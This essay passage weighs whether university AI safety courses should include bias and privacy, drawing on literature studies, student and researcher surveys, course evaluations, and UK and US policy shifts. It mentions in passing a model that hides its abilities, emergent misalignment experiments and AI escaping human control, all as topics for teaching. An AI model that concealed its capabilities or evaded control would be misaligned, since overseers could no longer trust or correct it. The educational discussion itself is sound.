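Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at what papers contain instead. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on AI safety, including preprints from prominent labs and researchers. A language model read each paper and scored it from 1 to 4 on two questions: how seriously it engaged with the other field, and how far it integrated the two fields' concerns. Counting scores of 3 and 4 as high gives four modes of engagement:

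| Mode | Engagement | Integration | What it looks like | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | The paper ignores the other field or mentions it in passing | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | Both sets of concerns appear, but the paper avoids the tensions between them | 72 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | The paper attacks the other field's assumptions or priorities | 32 |
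| Critical bridging | High | High | The paper faces the disagreements and looks for problems to work on together | 59 |

Of the papers the model could read in full, 95.4% were disengaged. Few papers in either field were confrontational, but the share was more than four times as high in ethics as in safety.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scores can only show that a paper doesn't discuss them. Someone who writes about noisy training data and never mentions fairness may not be refusing to discuss it. The scores are also uncertain. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves, their initial agreement was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the language model's reasons and revised some of their own scores,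 but this made the check less independent. The model had first classified only 100 of these papers as disengaged, so it may have missed some bridging papers among the disengaged papers they didn't check.

Neither study shows that safety and ethics have separate subject matter. Co-authorship mostly depends on who shares a lab, a funder or a conference. Physicists and chemists seldom write papers together, yet both need to learn thermodynamics. Roytburg and Miller themselves think the barriers between safety and ethics are more social and institutional than intellectual.

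Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that AI safety and AI ethics researchers work on several of the same problems, including misleading benchmarks, opaque models, weak governance and malicious use. Both fields also study what happens when the data a system receives in use differs from its training data. Safety researchers ask whether the system still works, and ethics researchers ask whether it is still fair. The same mechanism is involved when a cleaning robot trained in an office is used in a factory, and an instructor could teach the safety and fairness examples in one session.

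But the two fields can use similar headings for different questions. An ethics researcher may use "explanation" to mean something that tells a rejected applicant what to change, while a safety researcher may mean an account of which parts of a network produce a behaviour. The technical work also overlaps much less than the discussion of values. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with resistance to attacks, although a fifth of the disengaged papers did. Nearly half of the bridging papers mentioned discrimination and related harms as a risk, but they were, if anything, less likely than disengaged papers to work on making systems fairer.

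Safeguards that interfere with each other are some of the most promising material for a shared course. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups, and a proof that making a model both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. Students need to know both fields to understand these conflicts. Roytburg and Miller propose a benchmark that requires a model to resist jailbreaks and treat groups equally at the same time, which would make a good class project.

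### Injustice as an illustration

Critics can object that the shared-mechanism view reduces injustice to a teaching aid. Black patients who missed out on care become an example of a badly chosen target before the class turns to superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety's textbook is open to a similar complaint because it presents fairness mainly as one of the values a system might have to respect. Obermeyer and colleagues wanted researchers to study biased medical software for its own sake, not just as an example of bias elsewhere.

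An instructor can draw a general lesson from a particular injustice without being disrespectful. Medical students learn from patients, and nobody thinks the patients matter less for it. The more serious worry is what the instructor will leave out after explaining the mechanism.

Obermeyer and colleagues say it was reasonable for the health algorithm to predict costs, because one purpose of the programme was to save money. For a hospital's accountants, the software may have had roughly the right objective. Calling this objective misspecified assumes that the programme should serve the sickest patients. A class that goes straight to the technical lesson would therefore miss the question that ethics researchers tend to ask first, which is whose interests the objective served. It would also miss the useful point about alignment that an AI system can do exactly what its owner intends and still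 harm everyone else.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe a related danger in research, where one community can use the other's concerns as "rhetorical cover" without changing its own methods or priorities. A safety course that gave the hospital study a single slide and then spent eleven sessions on other subjects could face the same criticism.

A course can avoid this by spending longer on fewer cases. Zare, Ramesh and Faklaris (2026), in *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education*, examined the materials of six courses in detail. The courses with the strongest social criticism often didn't fully explain the technical causes of harm, while the more technical ones did but paid less attention to governance and to how organisations use AI. Courses built around cases or projects best connected the technical and social sides. Zare and colleagues want students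 to see how technical, organisational and social decisions combine to cause harm, without instructors reducing every harm to an algorithmic mechanism. Their findings are preliminary and come from syllabi and assignments, so they don't show what students learned.

An instructor who followed this advice might give the health algorithm two sessions. In the first, students would analyse the synthetic data and discover that cost was the wrong thing to predict. In the second, they would discuss why equally sick patients received unequal care, why so many organisations judged this kind of software by how well it predicted costs, and what hospitals owe the patients it passed over. The first session follows directly from the shared-mechanism view, but in the second, students would mostly be studying injustice for its own sake, so an instructor who includes it is also drawing on the broad-course view.

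The shared-mechanism view also leaves out many harms. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that some concerns appear almost only in ethics papers, such as data collection without consent, software that manages workers, and automated decisions that nobody can appeal. A few of these might have counterparts in catastrophic risk, but most would have to go to an ethics course, so for much of what ethics researchers study, the shared-mechanism view leads to the same result as the separate-courses view.

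## What students want from an AI safety course

Supporters of all three views can cite "student demand", partly because the phrase can mean different things. It can mean that students worry about a harm, enrol in a course that covers it, or are glad afterwards that they learned about it. These don't always go together. A student might worry mostly about finding a job, enrol in a safety course for its guest speakers, and end up valuing the sessions on interpretability most.

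### What worries students

Students worry most consistently about jobs, which none of the three views puts at the centre of a course. In a 2021 survey at an international university in Japan, 467 students each chose the most significant future moral problem with AI from a list of ten. Most (58%) chose unemployment, and 12% chose the effects of AI on human emotions and behaviour, while only 6% chose discrimination and 4% loss of privacy. Tan and colleagues cite these results as the concerns of Japanese students, although about two-thirds of the respondents weren't Japanese.

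Jobs also stand out in *Ahead of the Curve* (2026), which summarizes a fall 2025 survey by the California State University (CSU) system. Of the 80,626 students who took part, 82% worried about AI's effect on job security. CSU warns that these students chose to respond and may not represent the rest. Even a sample this large can be skewed if students with strong opinions were more likely to answer.

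Computing students have somewhat different worries, at least about the present. *Assessing Computer Science Student Attitudes Towards AI Ethics and Policy* (Weichert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 117 of them at a large American public university in fall 2024. The students could pick up to two effects of AI that worried them most now, and up to two they thought would be most important in the future. The most common present worries were deepfakes or misinformation, and data privacy. For the future, students picked deepfakes 20% less often, privacy 25% less often and bias 42% less often. They picked job losses, wealth inequality and effects on emotions and behaviour more often.

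Weichert and colleagues suggest that students expect better technology to solve the first three problems. That may be right, but the limit of two picks could also produce a similar pattern. A student who added job losses to her list might have had to drop bias, even if she expected it to be as harmful as ever.

Students' low concern about bias is unlikely to come from ignorance, since 88% in the same survey said they could explain to a newcomer how AI makes biased or harmful decisions. *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026), based on a survey of 100 people, similarly reports that 86% knew AI can pick up unintentional bias. Fewer than half could confirm having experienced it, perhaps because people often don't find out when it affects them. Most respondents (68%) thought that training developers to recognise and reduce bias would help, though answering a survey about bias probably made the problem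 seem more pressing to them.

### How the question changes the ranking

Students may rank bias near the bottom or in the middle of a list of AI risks, depending on how researchers describe it. In *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) studied 139 people, mostly graduate students in computer science and data science at a private American university. They first rated their concern about 12 named risks from 1 to 5. Misuse ranked first at 4.01, and bias ranked eleventh at 3.37, ahead of only "general AI risks".

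The students then rated the risk of ten applications of AI, without being told which risk each one illustrated. Nine of them match a named risk clearly:

| Risk | Rating when named | Rating in an example | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 3.98 | 3.14 | A smart-home assistant that learns people's habits |
| Misinformation | 3.95 | 3.29 | A personalised news feed |
| Security vulnerabilities | 3.83 | 3.07 | A financial adviser that analyses spending |
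| Autonomous weapons | 3.81 | 3.45 | Drones that respond to threats automatically |
| Lack of transparency | 3.81 | 3.17 | A tool that predicts medical conditions |
| Job displacement | 3.69 | 2.82 | Factory automation |
| Psychological effects | 3.63 | 2.38 | An assistant that manages daily routines |
| Social inequality | 3.55 | 2.43 | A learning platform that adapts to each student |
| Bias | 3.37 | 3.10 | A platform that ranks job applicants |

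Bias ranks last of these nine risks when students rate them by name, but fifth when they rate examples. It was also the only risk whose rating didn't fall by a statistically significant amount. Students seem to take fairness about as seriously as privacy when a program is ranking job applicants, even if the word "fairness" may not interest them much. The ranking depends on which examples Yu and colleagues chose, since applying for jobs is personally relevant to students and an adaptive learning platform sounds fairly harmless. But an instructor shouldn't assume from ratings of named risks that a session built around a good case of bias would bore the class.

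Survey results also depend on how many answers students can give. *Perceptions and Utilization of GenAI Tools among Data Science Students and Faculty* (2026) reports that 58.3% of data science students selected "ethical concerns or bias" when they could choose any number of concerns. The survey in Japan allowed one choice, and 6% picked discrimination. The two surveys differ in other ways, but people could cite one or the other to argue that students do or don't care about bias.

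Many surveys also ask about AI in students' own lives, where bias and extinction are both fairly distant concerns. Times Higher Education's *AI ‘double-edged sword’ increases anxiety among students* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of more than 1,200 Australian students, whose concerns included harm to their thinking, breaches of privacy, unfair competition for grades and false accusations of cheating. *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education* (2026) reports that when students considered AI systems that monitor them as they learn, they cared most about consent and opting out, and least about algorithmic bias and understanding how the algorithms work.

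Open-ended questions can reveal categories that a researcher's list would miss. In *Embedding ethics up front in AI and robotics*, a survey of future engineers, 39.8% had moral objections to some technology in AI or robotics. In their explanations, the most prominent concern was highly autonomous systems in warfare, criminal justice and healthcare. Sentencing software would normally go in an ethics course and lethal drones in a course on catastrophic risk, but these students objected to both because a machine would make grave decisions without human oversight. That gives some support to the shared-mechanism view.

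None of these surveys has a question comparing bias with extinction. Yu and colleagues published theirs in 2026 but collected the answers between November 2024 and February 2025. Respondents who feared human extinction could express that only under "general AI risks" or perhaps "autonomous weapons". The closest thing to a comparison is an earlier survey of 326 undergraduates at Harvard, which is not a typical university. Half worried that AI would increase economic inequality, and 40% thought the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war.

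### A message test with the public

Someone who wants to keep extinction out of the syllabus might cite *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a study of which messages about AI would move Americans to political action. The study tested three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025, 1,063 people each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, and the respondent chose the most and least compelling.

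Jobs did best, followed by children, and existential risk did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about concrete harms if they want people to sign petitions or contact their representatives. They suggest several reasons why existential risk did poorly, including that people avoid reminders of death and struggle to relate to dangers nobody has experienced.

This result transfers poorly to students, for several reasons:

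- Willingness to sign a petition is different from wanting to study something for a term. Plenty of people find black holes fascinating without wanting to lobby anyone about them.
- A campaign needs broad support, but an elective needs only a few dozen keen students. A subject that most people find off-putting can still fill a classroom.
- The respondents were a cross-section of the public. Among those aged 18 to 24, existential risk came fourth of six.
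- The method measures only relative appeal. Some theme has to come last, even if people find all six interesting.

Even if the test's results did transfer, they wouldn't settle the dispute over syllabi. The six themes didn't include bias or privacy. Weapons of mass destruction, which are a catastrophic risk, did better than inequality and mental health, which are much closer to the present-day harms in existing courses. An instructor who followed the results would again teach mostly about jobs.

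### What enrolment figures can show

Harvard's course attracted far more students than it could take. According to *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, 274 people filled in an interest form, and the course ended up with about 70 students. These figures show that a technical safety course can be popular, but they are much weaker evidence of which harms students wanted it to cover.

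Students who filled in the form couldn't know how many sessions each harm would get. Barak was still changing the schedule during the term, sometimes less than a week before class, according to one student's evaluation. The course's other attractions included guests from OpenAI, Anthropic and other well-known organisations, and a light workload for a graduate course, averaging about five and a half hours a week outside class. In Harvard's official evaluation, students gave 36 reasons for enrolling, and 14 of these were that the course met a requirement of their degree or department.

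The interest form took little effort, but to get in, applicants had to reproduce an experiment on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one narrow bad thing makes it misbehave in unrelated ways. The teaching staff selected students based on their scores, interest and background. This was sensible for a research seminar, but it favoured people who could already code and wanted to do technical work. A student who cared about discriminatory hiring and had never trained a model would have been less likely to get in, or to apply.

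Broader courses have also drawn large numbers, but we can learn almost nothing about demand for teaching on either kind of harm by comparing Harvard's 274 forms with Texas's 788 sign-ups. When the Texas course later grew from one credit to three, Biswas and colleagues report, 206 students completed it and seven withdrew. The mix of subjects had barely changed, so the drop presumably had more to do with the extra commitment or the number of places than with how students felt about bias. Differences in format could also affect the comparison with Harvard, as could Texas's decision to aim its course at students from every discipline.

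Some other figures are weak evidence of what students want from an AI safety course. The university where Weichert and colleagues ran their survey requires computer science majors to take an ethics course, so enrolment there reflects the requirement rather than student interest. About half of the students in CSU's survey wanted formal AI training, which could mean learning to use ChatGPT well. More usefully, over half of the Harvard undergraduates in the earlier survey wished for more classes on the future impacts of AI, though these could cover job losses, surveillance or extinction.

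An instructor could get much better evidence with little effort. The interest form could show half of the applicants a course description that includes three sessions on bias and privacy, and show the other half a description with three more sessions on catastrophic risk instead. Asking all applicants how likely they are to enrol would at least separate the appeal of the subject from the appeal of the speakers. Applicants should know that the syllabus isn't final.

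### What students valued afterwards

The Harvard students who rated the course liked it, giving it an average of 4.43 out of 5, compared with a mean of 3.99 for the department. But only 35 of 65 students gave a rating, which makes the comparison less secure than it looks. If the other 30 would have averaged below about 3.5, the whole class's average would have been lower than the department's mean. There is no particular reason to think they were that unhappy, and other courses have missing ratings too.

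A good overall rating also doesn't show which sessions students liked. Students praised the guest speakers more than almost anything else, and they also praised the readings and research projects. None of the published suggestions for improvement were for more material on bias, privacy or extinction. Four were for more technical material, as you would expect from a class selected partly through a coding task. Most of the others were about late instructions, unclear grading and similar problems.

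Three comments are more directly relevant to the syllabus. One student came to the course interested in algorithmic bias, environmental impact and data privacy, found it "eye-opening" to learn about AI safety from a more technical perspective, and said the course had clarified how technical research relates to these social concerns. Supporters of every view could cite this comment, because the student had wanted to learn about present-day harms, was happy with a course that had no session on bias, and valued the link to technical research.

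Another student wanted problem sets or more technical lectures, and complained that the lectures sometimes felt "very speculative, especially those on societal impacts". Harvard's societal lectures covered topics such as economic effects and possible futures. Measuring whether a hiring program favours men is much less speculative, so the complaint isn't necessarily an argument against teaching social subjects. Somebody else in the class singled out the economists' presentations as especially eye-opening.

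The harshest student critic wrote that the course "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel" and wanted far more discussion. The student also thought that posting recordings of nearly every class on YouTube discouraged controversy. The same paragraphs appear under two headings in the evaluation, so a quick reader could mistake one unhappy student for several. But the complaint wasn't entirely isolated. The teaching staff ran a separate questionnaire, which 21 of 69 students answered, and the head teaching assistant reports a "reasonably strong desire" for more chances to question speakers and challenge contested claims. ChatGPT wrote the summary of those answers, with little editing. A course could meet this demand without changing its topics, or by assigning critics such as Gebru and Torres.

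Tan and colleagues' course in Japan got similar ratings. Of the 35 students, 19 answered the survey, and 16 of those were satisfied. Ten commented on strengths and possible improvements. Some wanted coding or short demonstrations, which the course had deliberately avoided, and some wanted fewer guest lectures or deeper ones. At Harvard, guest lectures were the highlight. The difference suggests that satisfaction depends a good deal on the speakers and how well their talks fit the course, and neither evaluation can separate this from the effect of which harms the course covered. Tan and colleagues also acknowledge that a voluntary survey at the end of a course may over-represent satisfied students.

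Neither evaluation includes people who saw the syllabus and decided not to take the course. If a heavy emphasis on alignment puts off students who care about discrimination, their objections won't appear in the results. A course mostly about fairness would probably get good ratings too, from a different set of students.

Weichert and colleagues come closest to hearing from students outside a safety course. They interviewed 13 of their respondents, most of whom had taken or were taking the required ethics course. Only one wanted less AI ethics and policy in the curriculum. He thought two compulsory courses were too many and that he could study the subject on his own. The others disagreed about where it belongs. One felt instructors tend to leave ethics to the end of a course, and two doubted whether it was a good use of limited time in technical classes. Another was glad the university required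 a course that "completely focuses on ethics", since ethics isn't the focus of a technical class. This student seems to have come to favor separate courses after taking both kinds of class. Interviews with 13 volunteers show that some students hold these opinions, but not how common each one is.

### How much demand should count

An AI safety course based on students' worries would be mostly about employment. Hardly anyone in this debate wants that, so people who cite student demand are usually also relying on another reason to teach the harms they mention.

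Students can also be wrong about what they need to know. Weichert and colleagues treat the drop in concern about bias as a reason to teach it more, because they fear that future engineers will leave the problem to somebody else. The reasoning is plausible, but it applies equally well to catastrophic risk. If computing students rarely think about how an AI system might escape human control, an instructor could give that as a reason to teach it. If both high and low interest count as reasons to teach a subject, instructors can't use student interest to choose between subjects.

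What students want also depends partly on what they are taught. Harvard's head teaching assistant noticed that students choosing final projects preferred "flashy" topics from the lectures, such as persona vectors (patterns inside a model that correspond to character traits). No project was about discrimination, but the lectures hadn't covered it. If they had included two good sessions on bias, some groups might well have chosen it.

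Student demand should still count for something, because an elective needs students and bored students learn less. But this is mostly a reason to teach each subject well. Students in both the American and Japanese courses asked for more technical work, which an instructor could provide by having them test a hiring model for bias instead of listening to a lecture about it. Students who are worried about jobs might find that case especially interesting, since they will soon be applying for jobs themselves. An instructor could also leave two sessions open and let the class vote on them in the third week, once everyone knows a little about the options.

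The strongest reason to limit how much student demand shapes a safety course is that the course is mainly supposed to protect other people. A borrower rejected by a biased model has no say in what the model's future designers study, and neither do the people who would die in an engineered pandemic. Both groups depend on what graduates know how to prevent, whether or not the graduates enjoyed learning it.

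## How the choice affects standing with colleagues and institutions

People other than students decide whether a course runs. Colleagues sit on curriculum committees, advise students on what to take, and judge an instructor's work at promotion time. Funders and governments also have views about which AI risks deserve attention. An instructor who wants a course to last has a practical reason to consider how these groups will react to the syllabus.

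The argument for including bias and privacy in a safety course is that they make it respectable. A statistician who regards rogue AI as science fiction can still see the point of measuring a hiring model's error rates, and may view the rest of the syllabus more favorably as a result. David Krueger thinks the early AI safety community did something similar when it included self-driving car crashes among its concerns.

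The opposite argument is that these sessions can damage the course's reputation. A sociologist who finds one lecture on discrimination among eleven on alignment may suspect that the instructor added it to deflect criticism, and another colleague may see it as a political statement. But omitting the lecture doesn't make the course look neutral, because critics such as Gebru already associate courses on catastrophic risk with effective altruism.

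Nobody seems to have measured how colleagues judge a course by its syllabus. A researcher could ask each professor to rate one of three versions of a syllabus, with zero, one or three sessions on bias. If covering present-day harms makes a course respectable, ratings should rise with the number of sessions. If a single session looks like a token gesture, that version should get lower ratings than the one with none. For now, the best available evidence is about what researchers think of AI risks, how they treat each other's work, and what governments support.

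### What worries AI researchers most

Researchers at University College London (UCL) asked a very large group of possible colleagues about their worries. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, describe how they emailed 99,516 authors of AI preprints and kept the survey open from 20 June to 22 July 2024. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, and could put one answer in up to three of them. These categories matter most for the dispute over courses:

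| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse, meaning incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues call the figure for existential risk a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative risks. An instructor could cite the figure as a sign that colleagues will find a course about extinction eccentric.

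But a question about people's greatest worry can't show which worries they dismiss. If you asked homeowners what worried them most about their house, few would say fire, yet most would want a smoke alarm. Bias also scored low. Only about 40 more people named it than named existential risk, but that doesn't mean the 95% who didn't name it think discrimination is unimportant. In the same survey, almost everyone agreed that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups.

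The ranking also depends on how the team drew the categories. Bias and privacy together account for at most 8.5% of answers, and alignment and existential risk for at most 7.4%, so neither pair is far ahead. The largest category, misuse, is hard to assign to either side. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, says in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few of the people who worried about misuse described a specific case. Someone who wrote about "bad actors" could have been thinking of fake videos or engineered viruses.

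The people who answered may not be typical either. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, and the final data cover only 4.3% of the people invited. The answers are also more than two years old. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) points out that the survey predates reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

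The differences between groups may matter more to an instructor than the averages. Among researchers who think artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment and 2% named hype. Among those who don't, the figures were 1% and 10%. About half of all respondents thought AGI was inevitable and a quarter disagreed, so two departments could react quite differently to the same session on recursive self-improvement.

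Women were about twice as likely as men to name bias (8% versus 4%), so a mostly male department might give it less weight than a more balanced one would. But only small minorities of both sexes named it, and the survey can't show how men or women would vote on a syllabus.

### What researchers say about probability and concern

Researchers seem much more worried about extinction when a survey asks how likely it is. In October 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Asked to assume that machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%.

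These results may be consistent with UCL's. A computer scientist could think misinformation is certain to do damage, put the chance of extinction at 5%, and name misinformation as her greatest worry. She could still support a course on extinction, since most people would want somebody to study a 5% chance of everyone dying.

The wording of the probability question can be criticized too. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* applies the distraction argument to it. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the question treats AI researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. Grace and colleagues themselves warn that experts in AI aren't experts in forecasting. They also checked for participation bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates, which makes it less likely that only the most frightened researchers answered.

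They also asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, which avoids the problem of forecasting. False information came first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Bias that makes injustice worse came sixth by the share choosing "extreme", just ahead of a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals. For each of the 11 scenarios, more than 30% chose at least substantial concern. On this evidence, an instructor has little reason to expect colleagues to welcome teaching on bias but scoff at catastrophic risk, or the reverse.

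Grace and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to testing whether including present-day harms makes AI safety respectable. They defined AI safety research as work aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI and asked whether society should prioritise it more. Half of the respondents saw four examples of such research, and the other half saw the same four plus one about bias.

Adding bias as an example made no difference to support for AI safety research. Across both versions, 70% of the 1,329 respondents wanted society to give this research more priority. You would expect support to rise if including bias made the field more respectable, and to fall if it looked like a political gesture. The result therefore counts a little against both arguments, at least as general claims about AI researchers in 2023. But respondents could easily have skimmed past one extra example, and approving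 of research is different from approving of a colleague's course.

Colleagues can support safety research without respecting everyone who worries about AI. In the same survey, 55% of the 671 people asked thought that concerns about future AI risks came "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstandings of AI research. More than half also rated the problem of badly specified goals as very important or among the most important in the field. Such colleagues might respect a technically careful course on catastrophic risk but be suspicious of one that relied on dramatic stories.

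Opinion also varies by field. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of 327 researchers in computational linguistics, in which 36% agreed and 64% disagreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The survey dates from the year ChatGPT came out, and the same researchers might answer differently today.

### More recent surveys

AI Impacts, the research project that runs these surveys, has since released another round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The researchers answered in 2024, so even this round does not reflect the past two years of progress.

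A panel that forecasts AI's effects gave more recent answers, between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progressed slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progressed rapidly.

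Other recent figures sound far more alarming, partly because they use a lower threshold for catastrophe. The panel of 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) thought that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030. A catastrophe in that study could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion. Someone who tells a curriculum committee that "experts expect a catastrophe" should say what kind of catastrophe they mean.

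The same 272 experts put false information among the most important risks, along with weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities and the centralisation of power. Their ranking of a present-day harm alongside mass-casualty risks makes a mixed syllabus easier to defend, though it supports a session on disinformation more than one on bias.

Worry about the pace of AI may also have become more common. In 2023, 35% of respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey said they would feel most optimistic if AI progressed more slowly. Sandle (November 2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The surveys' questions differ too much to measure a trend, but the results suggest that a course on catastrophic risk would look less strange to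 AI researchers now than it would have a few years ago.

### How researchers treat work from the other field

Researchers judge each other by their methods as well as their opinions about AI. Teaching on discrimination or emotional reliance often draws on methods that many computer scientists rarely use, such as interviews and field studies. *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025) reports that AI researchers want AI to reflect human values but don't pay attention to social science research.

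Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 about the barriers to doing research with human participants. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than the others did, and rated human methods less highly than researchers from sociotechnical fields did.

Some interviews describe how a choice of topic or method can damage a researcher's reputation. One student, whose adviser cared mainly about benchmarks and building more general AI, planned to "shoehorn in" the subjects that mattered while making the doctorate look like ordinary AI research. Another interviewee avoided human studies for fear that theorists would see them as "'woman' research". A lecturer who adds interviews with rejected job applicants to a technical course could meet the same prejudice, which might well hurt a woman more than a man.

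The survey results are less discouraging. Respondents rated barriers to human research from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). Effects on their career averaged 0.93, compared with 2.6 for lack of time and 2.3 for lack of funding. For most of these researchers, reputation was a smaller obstacle than limited resources. Bo and colleagues add that career pressures can be severe for some people, which an average hides.

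Respondents also rated the risk of four scenarios. They put human extinction and decision biases in the higher-risk half, and researchers from different disciplines largely agreed about how serious each scenario was. An instructor who teaches both subjects would have allies in this group, but it isn't a typical faculty. Bo and colleagues recruited mostly through a conference that brings the two fields together, and they warn that people sceptical of human research are probably underrepresented.

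Even at that conference, some people felt the fields weren't on equal terms. One interviewee said "the safety groups have money and presence", and another thought the opportunities to connect the fields had been superficial. A technical researcher also suspected that some people in AI safety are prejudiced against traditional academia, because much of the work they admire comes from elsewhere. A professor who adds sessions to please a department might therefore lose some credibility with the safety community.

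Bo and colleagues use the term "human-washing" for research that includes human participants superficially, so that it appears more valid than it is. A course can do something similar with a single guest lecture on discrimination, and colleagues who study discrimination are the most likely to notice. One session in which students test a model for bias and must defend their choice of measure would take no more time and would be harder to dismiss.

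### What governments changed in 2025

On 14 February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, says the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as risks the institute will focus on. The *International AI Safety Report* a year later also included many present-day harms but left out bias.

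People disagreed about how much had changed. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change". eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the new focus a significant departure from the institute's original November 2023 mandate. Alondra Nelson had complained in 2024 that the institute was narrowing the meaning of AI safety, which gives Kyle some support because it suggests the narrowing began before the new name. But the announcement made the exclusion of bias explicit. According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, critics included Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI.

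Ten days later, Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that his department was supporting work on bias and discrimination through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. It also had separate work on AI assurance, which covers safe and responsible adoption. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) argued that the change matched what the public expected of such an institute. Moving work on bias to another programme applies the separate-courses view to government, and it likewise works only if that programme has enough money and staff.

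The American changes went further because they concerned whether standards should mention some of these subjects at all. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which lists fairness among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had sent new terms to the US AI Safety Institute's outside partners. The terms no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or AI fairness, and included a request to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". In July, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its framework.

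An American instructor who dropped bias from the syllabus and taught only catastrophic risk wouldn't necessarily have pleased the officials behind the new terms, which removed "AI safety" along with "AI fairness". Official priorities can also change faster than a university curriculum. In 2022, the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights made protection from algorithmic discrimination one of its five principles, so an instructor who followed both documents would have redesigned the course twice in three years.

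### Courses that need funding or approval

None of these statements told universities what to teach, and they matter most to an instructor who wants funding from a body with a defined remit. The British institute would be a poor source of help for a course on discriminatory hiring, but a more plausible one for a course on cyberattacks. Bo and colleagues note that past grant schemes, including the institute's Alignment Project and one from OpenAI, mainly targeted technical safety. They think the wording of these schemes discourages people from proposing other kinds of work.

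Money from AI companies could also affect an instructor's standing. Most researchers in the UCL survey worried that the technology industry has too much influence over AI research priorities. Colleagues who share that worry might object to a company-funded course whatever its mix of topics. They might be especially suspicious if it left out harms that people are already suing the company over.

Approval inside a university probably depends more on local circumstances than on national politics. A committee may ask whether the new course duplicates an existing one, whether the instructor is qualified to teach it, and what students will be able to do afterwards. Three sessions on algorithmic fairness could look like an intrusion if the philosophy department already teaches it, but leaving it out could look careless if nobody does. The instructor can find out which is more likely by showing a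 draft syllabus to the person who teaches the nearest ethics course, who may also agree to give a lecture or recommend a reading.

A concrete description can help with sceptics of both kinds. A committee learns more from "students test a hiring model for unequal error rates" than from "AI and justice", and more from "students try to detect a model that hides its abilities" than from "existential risk". An instructor who describes a course this way doesn't have to disguise anything, unlike the doctoral student with the unsympathetic adviser, who felt forced to.

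A funder's priorities don't have to determine the whole syllabus either. Suppose a grant pays for the computing that students use in four sessions on cyberattacks and fraud. The instructor can still use the free synthetic data to teach a session on the biased health algorithm, which would take time but almost none of the department's money.

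## What the division of class time teaches students about priorities

Students mostly have to guess why an instructor gives one subject more sessions than another. They may conclude that the subject with more sessions matters more, that it takes longer to explain, or that the instructor knows more about it.

Education researchers use the term "hidden curriculum" for what students learn from the way a school or course works, such as which subjects come first and which ones count towards a grade. Philip Jackson introduced the phrase in 1968 for the unstated expectations pupils have to master at school. The "null curriculum", a term from the American education scholar Elliot Eisner, is what students never get the chance to learn. Eisner thought omissions matter because people can't consider options they have never heard of. A college textbook chapter, *6.2 Sociological Influences of the Four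 Curricula*, contrasts both with the explicit curriculum, the knowledge and skills a school openly sets out to teach.

### One late session on the other subject

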